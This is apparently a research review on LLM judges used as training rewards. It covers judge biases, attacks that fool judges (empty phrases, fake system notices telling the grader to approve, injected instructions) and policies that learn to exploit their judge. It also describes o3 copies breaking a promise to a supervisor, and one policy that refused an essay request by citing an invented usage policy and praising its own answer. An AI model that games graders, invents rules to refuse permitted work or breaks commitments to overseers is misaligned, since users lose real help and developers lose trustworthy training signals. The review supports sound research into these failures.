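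The bias was much larger in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open model families. The judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, and swapping the answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Choosing at random would reverse only half, so the order must have influenced the verdicts.

Other judges prefer the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries. Its verdict depended on their order in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it picked the second summary both times. The same model had a bias of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test, so a low bias on one task doesn't guarantee a low bias on another. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts.

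Judges are most prone to order bias when two answers are similar in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) asked judges which of two texts students would find easier, using teachers' choices as the standard, and found order bias mostly on pairs that were close in difficulty. Rollouts from one policy are often close in quality.

The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Awuni and colleagues point out that this discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

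Order bias weakens a quality reward's training signal more than it misdirects it, because the policy can't choose where its answer appears. Suppose the judge compares each rollout with the reference model's answer, always sees the rollout second, and picks the second answer regardless of content 40% of the time. If it judges correctly the rest of the time, it accepts every rollout that is better than the reference answer and 40% of those that are worse. The difference between these rates, $J$, is 0.6, and the policy still learns in the right direction.

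### Length, citations and tone

Judges' biases about length and tone are more dangerous because a policy can easily change both in its answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for long answers, with a correlation between difference in length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They caution that they used only one set of comparison instructions. With 2,391 pairs, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.02, so the differences between judges in this correlation mean little.

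Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave judges a harder test. Each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer when some other feature made the incorrect one more appealing. In one set, a language model added invented studies and institutions to 500 incorrect answers and left the correct ones plain. In another, it made the incorrect answers sound certain and the correct ones hesitant.

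The team also tried two corrections. One was a warning about the specific bias in the judge's prompt. The other was self-critique, in which the judge examined its first verdict for bias and then decided again. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the judge chose the correct answer:

| Feature favouring the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | With warning | With self-critique | Gemma 4 26B | With warning | With self-critique |
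|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Professional formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 |

Invented citations did the most damage, leaving Gemma no better than guessing. A warning was the better correction for them. In its self-critiques, Claude often identified a citation as fabricated but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

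Warning the judge about length bias made almost no difference, but self-critique helped a lot. Chen and colleagues' instruction to their judge not to let length influence its verdict may therefore achieve little by itself. Self-critique takes a lot of compute in training because every verdict needs extra passes through the judge.

Some of the errors in the table may be ordinary mistakes on difficult questions. But these tests always had a correct answer for the judge to find, so style may influence the verdict more than the table suggests when two rollouts are equally correct.

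The confident tone misled these judges much less than the citations did. A bias against honest uncertainty is a greater concern for accuracy training, because it would push the policy to express less uncertainty even when its answer may be wrong. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and human readers did not.

Judges can also miss serious faults in polished work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. It gave one service 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, although the program never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1. In another case, the code discarded every error without reporting it, and the judge praised this as defensive.

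The evidence on flattery is less direct. The closest measurement in Yin and colleagues' study is of positive tone, which lowered the judges' accuracy more than confidence did. A warning about positive tone helped Claude and Gemma by a few points but didn't help gpt-oss-120b. However, a cheerful answer doesn't necessarily praise the user or agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues did test agreement with false beliefs, but on conventional reward models, which don't write out verdicts as an LLM judge does. A developer worried about flattery should test the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in whether they flatter the user.

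Such tests must also control for length, because an apparent preference for citations could be a preference for the extra words they add. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), for example, measures biases other than length only on pairs in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the preferred one.

### A preference for familiar text

Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. This bias is hard to measure because those answers may actually be better. To separate the two explanations, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families assessed all four families' answers to 194 prompts, but no judge assessed its own output.

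Every model family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. A simpler calculation, comparing one judge's support for different families, would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and zero for Yi. That calculation doesn't separate bias from answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest while Yi's were the weakest.

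Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. On average, judges assigned about twice as high a probability to each token of an answer from their own family as to each token of an answer from another. Accounting for this difference in the statistical model reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. The bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower than their quality deserved.

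*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists the usual correction, which is to use a judge from a different family. This matters most when a developer compares different models. In GRPO, all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so a bonus for the whole family cancels out, but a preference for predictable wording wouldn't, because some rollouts are more predictable than others. If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, such a preference could pull the policy back towards its old style, somewhat like a KL penalty.

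### Empty answers and instructions to the judge

Some judges mark a response correct even when it contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and say whether the response is correct. They submitted ten responses that contained no answer to questions from five sets, mostly mathematics. Four were a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

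| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share accepted | Response with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | A blank space |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:" and "Solution" |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution" |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | A blank space |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |

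The rates behind the averages varied widely between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems in one mathematics set but on none in a set covering many subjects. Larger judges weren't reliably safer, as the two Qwen models show.

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject empty openings. They started with 160,000 existing graded answers. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples. The resulting judge accepted the empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, and it agreed with human graders as often as GPT-4o did.

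An earlier judge with the same base model, trained on only the original 160,000 examples, already had an average of 1.1% and a worst case of 11.5%. Ordinary judge training therefore removed most of the problem, and the extra examples removed most of what was left.

Simpler defences were less reliable. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, worked very well on mathematics, where Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to 0%. On general reasoning questions, its rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A quality judge can't use this defence, because it needs the question to tell whether the answer is relevant. Zhao and colleagues did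 not test judges that grade the whole answer from 1 to 10, and these may react differently to an empty response.

An answer can also contain instructions to the judge, such as a request for full marks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses optimisation to find text that manipulates the verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which short, realistic additions to an answer produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on judges based on Qwen and Gemma. Those additions were not written instructions, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of instructions.

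Yin and colleagues tested a milder form of persuasion, a cue about which answer most people prefer. gpt-oss-120b chose the right answer in 88.4% of these cases, and in 92.8% after self-critique. The usual defence against instructions inside an answer is to mark the answer clearly as material for grading and tell the judge to ignore any instructions in it. A program can also delete them before grading.

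### Agreement with people

Developers often justify a judge by how often it agrees with people. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues' 21 judges agreed with human preferences 79–85% of the time. The team also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges scored only 0.38 to 0.51.

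Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between percentage agreement and kappa, as Norman and colleagues claim it does. With their own chance level of about one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, but they report 0.51. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, and kappa probably includes them, which would explain much of the difference.

How well a judge performs depends just as much on the choice of test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

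Agreement can also look better than it is if the developer measures it on the examples used to improve the judge's prompt. Wahi's code judge agreed exactly with senior engineers on 12 of the 15 code directories used for tuning (80%). With the same prompt, it matched the labels on 28 of the 54 directories in the full suite (51.9%). If its results on the first 15 were unchanged, it matched on only 16 of the other 39 (41%). But engineers had scored only the first 15. Another model, which Wahi had tuned to match the engineers, labelled the rest, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the two sets of labels.

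Wahi made four attempts to improve the judge's rubric, none with lasting benefit. Having the judge write its explanation before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, or three compared with the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the score first usually produced the better policy, but they were comparing policies, not the judge's agreement.

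### New questions and newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how well a judge's training carries over to other answers and questions. They fine-tuned three models as judges, each with three training methods. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model to the same mathematics problem. The older models solved 17–26% of the problems and the newer ones 42–50%.

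Judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but the training data also mattered, because judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them. Questions absent from the judge's training caused larger losses, lowering accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points.

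These results are for fine-tuned judges, so they may not apply to a large model that only follows a prompt. They matter for a quality reward because the policy changes during training, so its later answers may differ from those the developer used to check the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a stronger model's.

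## How does a model in training learn to exploit its judge?

A policy in training sometimes happens to sample a bad answer that its judge accepts. The update then makes similar answers more probable, so the policy samples them more often and collects more reward. Researchers call this judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Two experiments from late 2026 followed the process step by step on mathematics problems, where a program can check which answers are correct.

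### Which error comes first

A policy can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the flawed answer and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per training step, $p$ is the share of rollouts that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those rollouts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of bad answers of this kind that the judge rewards at each step.

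Suppose 1% of rollouts consist of an empty phrase, the judge accepts it 60% of the time, and each step has 256 rollouts. The exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92, so this phrase would probably have stayed rare, even though the judge accepts it more often than not. A phrase in 3% of rollouts is more dangerous even if the judge accepts it only 30% of the time, because its exposure is 2.3.

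Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with whole-number answers. The only reward was a judge's decision to accept or reject each answer after comparing it with a reference answer. The team tracked 14 patterns that contain no solution, including a lone "{", the opener "Thought process:", a bare claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice with instructions for the grader to approve. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems, estimated $p$ from 4,000 sampled answers, and recorded a prediction. During training, a rule-based checker supplied gold labels, which are trusted measures of whether an answer is correct, but did not contribute to the reward.

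The original policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar problem in coding tasks, where models were very slow to learn to cheat, if they learned at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers, and replaced some of these examples with ones showing the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these rates across three starting policies, so the same judge error was common in one policy and rare in another. This let them test whether frequency itself matters.

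The 36 main runs, each 300 steps long, included 24 with four core judges, nine with three other judges, and three controls without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that showed it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, none of them controls. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two.

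The false-positive rate alone was much better at predicting which patterns would be exploited at all than which would be exploited first. Over all patterns in the 24 core runs, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in 93.7%. Auditing the judge therefore gives a good idea of which patterns are dangerous, but a developer also has to sample from the policy to learn which one it will exploit first.

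A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was more accurate than the older model it was fine-tuned from, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older model. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the older one in only one. Ordinary answers almost never contain patterns like "{", so testing a judge on them can't reveal this weakness.

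### Takeovers and patches

Planted patterns filled about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is far more than a developer would expect to find in real data. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or the frequency. Exposure named the first exploited pattern in all six. One run, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, began like this:

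| Pattern | Share of rollouts | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |

The policy was exploiting "{" by step 40. Ten steps later it was also exploiting "Thought process:", which had replaced "{" by the end of the run. At the start, the judge accepted only about a fifth of the policy's answers, so an accepted "{" received a high advantage. Once most of each group consisted of "{", the average acceptance rate approached 69%, and only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still gain. Exposure before training predicts the first exploit but not which one dominates by the end.

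The takeover also shows that 1.92 is not a general safety limit, since "Thought process:" started well below it. The number is also a poor guide for other batch sizes. Doubling the rollouts doubles the exposure, but the update averages over rollouts, so it reinforces the pattern no more strongly. The share of rollouts that were rewarded exploits, about 0.75% (1.92 out of 256), is easier to carry over, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test this because they used only one batch size.

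Blocking a single pattern did little to prevent exploitation. In two further runs, the team used a rule to reject the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the matching main run. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues split the problems by difficulty. The original policy solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. All exploitation occurred on hard problems. In seven of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the problem set, exploitation occurred in the run on hard problems.

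GRPO's advantages explain much of this. Let $q$ be the share of a group that the judge accepts. A pattern's average advantage is then proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses early in training. A response pattern that they wrongly accept 60% of the time gets an average advantage of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4, or +1.0, where 0.4 is the standard deviation of the reward. On easy problems, the judges accepted about 65% of responses, so the same pattern gets (0.6 − 0.65)/0.48, or about −0.1. Honest attempts earn more reward on average in the easy set, so the pattern disappears.

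The size of an exploit's advantage matters as well as its sign. An accepted exploit on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem, because few other rollouts in the group received any reward. This comparison is imperfect because the hard and easy problems also came from different sources. All the results come from one small policy and 14 known exploit patterns, and a larger policy might find exploits that nobody has listed.

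### Wrong answers that look right

A quality judge usually has no reference answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studies this situation on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The judge saw a problem and a solution and judged whether the final result was correct, without writing out any reasoning. The reward came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of policy and judge ("cells"), with two to four runs per cell.

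Before training, these judges already accepted between 16% and 56% of the policies' wrong answers, even though nobody had planted errors in the judges. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy got about 78% of its early rollouts wrong, and its weakest Qwen judge accepted roughly 45% of wrong answers. About 35% of all rollouts (0.78 × 0.45) were therefore rewarded mistakes, compared with the 0.75% at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation begin.

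Nine of the 12 cells appear below, with acceptance and accuracy at the start and after 150 steps. Both were measured on 200 problems that Wang kept out of training, with the policy always choosing its most probable next token. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Depth is the fraction of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge would accept late in training. For example, if the false-positive rate rises from 16% to 47%, depth is (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.37.

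| Policy | Judge | AUC at start | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.989 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.975 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.816 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.853 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.673 |
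| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.374 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.965 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.654 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.414 |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in every experimental condition where Wang logged it. Accuracy stayed flat with the best judge and fell sharply with the worst. Average accuracy never rose more than four points above its starting value in any condition, and four points is about the size of the sampling error.

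The exploits were ordinary solutions with a mistake. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy set out every step correctly, then added the three numbers to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1. A filter for suspicious strings would not have flagged it.

These results also show that a judge's average accuracy guarantees little about the outcome of training. Before training, the weakest Qwen judge accepted 80% of the smaller policy's correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones. If the judge's errors were random, this difference ($J$ = 0.35) would push the policy towards correct answers. But the policy's accuracy fell to 9%, so the judge's errors must have depended on features of the answers that the policy could learn to produce.

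Accuracy on the training rollouts rose early in 11 of the 12 cells, so a developer who watched only those rollouts would have thought the policy was improving. In the four rising cells that Wang checked, most of the gain was sharpening, meaning that the policy sampled its most probable answer more consistently without getting better at arithmetic. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy under random sampling rose by 23 points in 50 steps, while the accuracy of its most probable answers changed by only 3.5 points, which could be chance.

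### The same training with correct labels

To test whether accuracy had stayed flat because the training was too short or the policies too weak, Wang repeated the recipe with gold labels as the reward, using two runs per policy and measuring accuracy on 500 problems. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The recipe could therefore improve this policy's accuracy, but it did not do so when the judge supplied the reward.

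The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so its flat accuracy under the best judge isn't evidence against that judge. Its collapses under the two weakest judges are evidence against them, because it still solved 32% of the 200 test problems after 150 steps with gold labels, compared with 2% and 9% under those judges.

### Does the size of the judge or of the policy matter more?

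Wang wanted to know whether hacking depends on how much more capable the policy is than the judge, or on how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the policy.

The depth of hacking varied with the judge and tended to be lower when the judge's AUC was higher. Across the 12 cells, the rank correlation between depth and AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was hacked less deeply, but size predicted depth poorly across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same policy.

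Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance also count against the gap between judge and policy as an explanation. In one, the small policy was trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter one. The gap was wider in the first pairing, whether Wang measured it by parameters or by skill. Yet the small policy fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner, and the final depth was 0.40 higher.

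Twelve cells are too few to settle the question. Wang defines the gap as a transformed AUC minus a number that depends only on the policy's accuracy, so with just two policies, the gap and the AUC rise and fall almost together. The gap's correlation with depth was −0.30, and the difference from −0.69 could be due to chance. The cells also share judges and policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent observations, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of hacking was clearly different from zero.

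The experiment provides even less evidence about a judge weaker than its policy. Only one cell had a smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, and it solved the problems about as well as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy it graded. The policy fooled both this judge and a Qwen2.5 judge of the policy's own size almost completely, so the experiment could not show whether a smaller judge is easier to fool. For developers, this suggests choosing a judge by how well it distinguishes the policy's good answers from its bad ones, rather than by its parameter count.

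### The older picture: first better, then worse

The standard account of training against an imperfect judge comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised policies against the imitations and checked the results with the original. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true score followed

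$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true score rises to about 1.36 at $d = 2.7$, returns to zero at $d = 7.4$ and then turns negative, while the imitation's own score keeps rising. Researchers call the decline after the peak overoptimisation. Larger reward models overoptimised less, which agrees with Wang's results within each family. The size of the policy made little difference, though Gao and colleagues had only two sizes.

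Wang found the decline but no clear improvement before it. The closest result to an early peak was a 3.7-point gain at step 40, for the larger policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which could have been noise. Accuracy then fell to 43%. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, because their reward models were trained on the same scores that later measured success, so early gains in reward were likely to be gains in those scores too. Wang's judges were general-purpose models with a short prompt, and even correct labels improved the larger policy by only about five points, so there was little improvement to see before the decline began.

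The difference matters to anyone who plans to stop training when quality peaks, because if quality never rises, the best point to stop is before training starts.

### When the judge is one term of two

Both 2026 experiments made the judge the only reward. With a target reward $t$ and a judge's verdict of weight $w$, a flawed pattern spreads if

$$(t_1 - t_0) + w\,(\mathrm{FPR} - q_0) > 0$$

where $t_1$ is the pattern's average target reward, $t_0$ is that of the other rollouts, and $q_0$ is how often the judge accepts those other rollouts. Neither team tested such a combination, so the consequences below are inferences from the formula.

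Training for some target behaviours makes fooling the judge less rewarding. Under Chen and colleagues' factuality reward, a response of just "{" makes no claims, so it earns nothing for precision. Even if it always fooled the judge, it would get only the 0.1 bonus, while an honest answer with 20 supported claims out of 40 gets 0.49. The fluent wrong solutions would also lose reward if the fact-checker caught the mistake.

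Some targets make the judge easier to exploit. Suppose the target is brevity, and the brevity reward is 0.5 higher for a one-word reply than for an ordinary answer. The judge adds 1 to the reward for each reply it accepts, and it accepts 90% of ordinary answers. If the judge were the only reward, training would favour one-word replies only if the judge accepted more than 90% of them. With the brevity reward added, training favours them once the judge accepts more than 40%. A judge that is safe as the only reward can therefore fail to preserve quality when a target reward is added, because the target reward can make up for the judge's rejections.

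A low weight on the judge's score doesn't always limit the damage. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the judge's weight cancels whenever all the rollouts in a group have the same target score. The policy then trains against the judge alone on that prompt.

When the judge acts as a gate, a bad answer that fools it receives the full target reward. Suppose a bad answer has a target score of 1.0 and a good one 0.8, and the good one passes the gate 95% of the time, for an average reward of 0.76. The bad answer earns a higher average reward if it passes more than 76% of the time. Several of Wang's judges accepted at least that share of wrong answers by the end of training.

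Chen and colleagues' factuality experiment is still the best evidence that a judge can remain reliable as one of two reward terms. But it tested only one training setup, with a target that penalises empty answers, so it provides little evidence about training for brevity or tone.

### Do such models come to care about graders?

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without having any concept of a judge. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts on it. A well-known game-playing agent that spun its boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, although it had no concept of a reward. A model that considers faking a test result but decides against it because a grader would notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended. Lyu and colleagues' policy needed only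 a few chance successes to learn to write "{", so its behaviour is no evidence of reward-seeking.

If a model seeks reward, its good behaviour may depend on its beliefs about who is grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure this dependence. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one way of writing a Python list and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

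If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other party, $f$ a coding style and $\neg f$ its opposite, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses style $f$ in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The design needs an opposing party because, in early tests with only one party, models assumed that others shared that party's preference, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please the user. The preference is kept out of the prompt, though including it would have been simpler, because a capable model may recognise the test and change its behaviour.

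Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as reinforcement learning went on. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other.

They also tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it:

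| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy broke its promise about as often without any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest.

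Two checks support the measure. In short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each of three models had been fine-tuned to please. It also rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the measure moved far less in a Kimi K2.5 model with similar training, which had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

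The results concern a fictional code grader and one developer's training run, so the trend may not hold for other models or for training against a judge of general quality. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on OLMo 3, using copies from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the effect didn't replicate. OLMo 3 may have had too little of this training, or too weak a notion of its grader, for the tendency to appear. A null result from one course project can't rule out what Højmark and colleagues saw in o3, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning makes every model a reward-seeker.

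## Which kinds of judge hold up best as a reward?

A judge that does well on a test of judging can still be a poor reward, so it is more useful to compare the policies trained with different judges. In one such comparison, from March 2026, judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to do far better than judges that did not, but the policies trained with them had learned to write answers that deceived a much stronger judge. Rubrics make a judge more accurate, yet a policy can meet more of the criteria while its answers get worse overall. A judge also has to distinguish between several answers to the same prompt, an ability that the usual measures of accuracy barely measure.

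### Judges that reason before scoring

A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before it gives a score, while a non-reasoning judge gives the score immediately. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, compared the two by training policies with each kind as the reward. Because the quality of an open-ended answer cannot be measured exactly, the researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. They had it score answers from 0 to 9 to produce about 164,000 training examples, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores.

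The non-reasoning judges learned only to predict the gold-standard judge's scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning (distillation), then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded predictions close to its scores. Each judge then provided the only reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge scored the policies on 1,000 other prompts.

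Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their score from the gold-standard judge fell. With a larger non-reasoning judge, the gold-standard score began to fall later and usually reached a higher peak. With the distilled reasoning judges, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

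The judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge gave no warning of this difference. The table shows it on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Hacked the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Hacked the judge |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Hacked the judge |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Scored highly |
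| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Scored highly |

The most accurate judge in the table failed as a reward, and the least accurate succeeded. The amount of reasoning a judge wrote also mattered. Policies hacked a judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that wrote about 200, and the best 8B judge wrote almost 1,000.

### How the policies got their high scores

When the team read the answers, the reasoning judges looked much less successful. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, refused, saying that platform rules forbade essays. It then wrote a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, followed by a note that the refusal was correct and well explained. Next it invented a usage policy that banned exactly this request, and finished by praising its answer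 again. The policy used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples the team inspected.

The gold-standard judge gave such answers high scores. Its prompt already contained rules against manipulation, which the team had added after early experiments. Further rules aimed at this pattern did not help.

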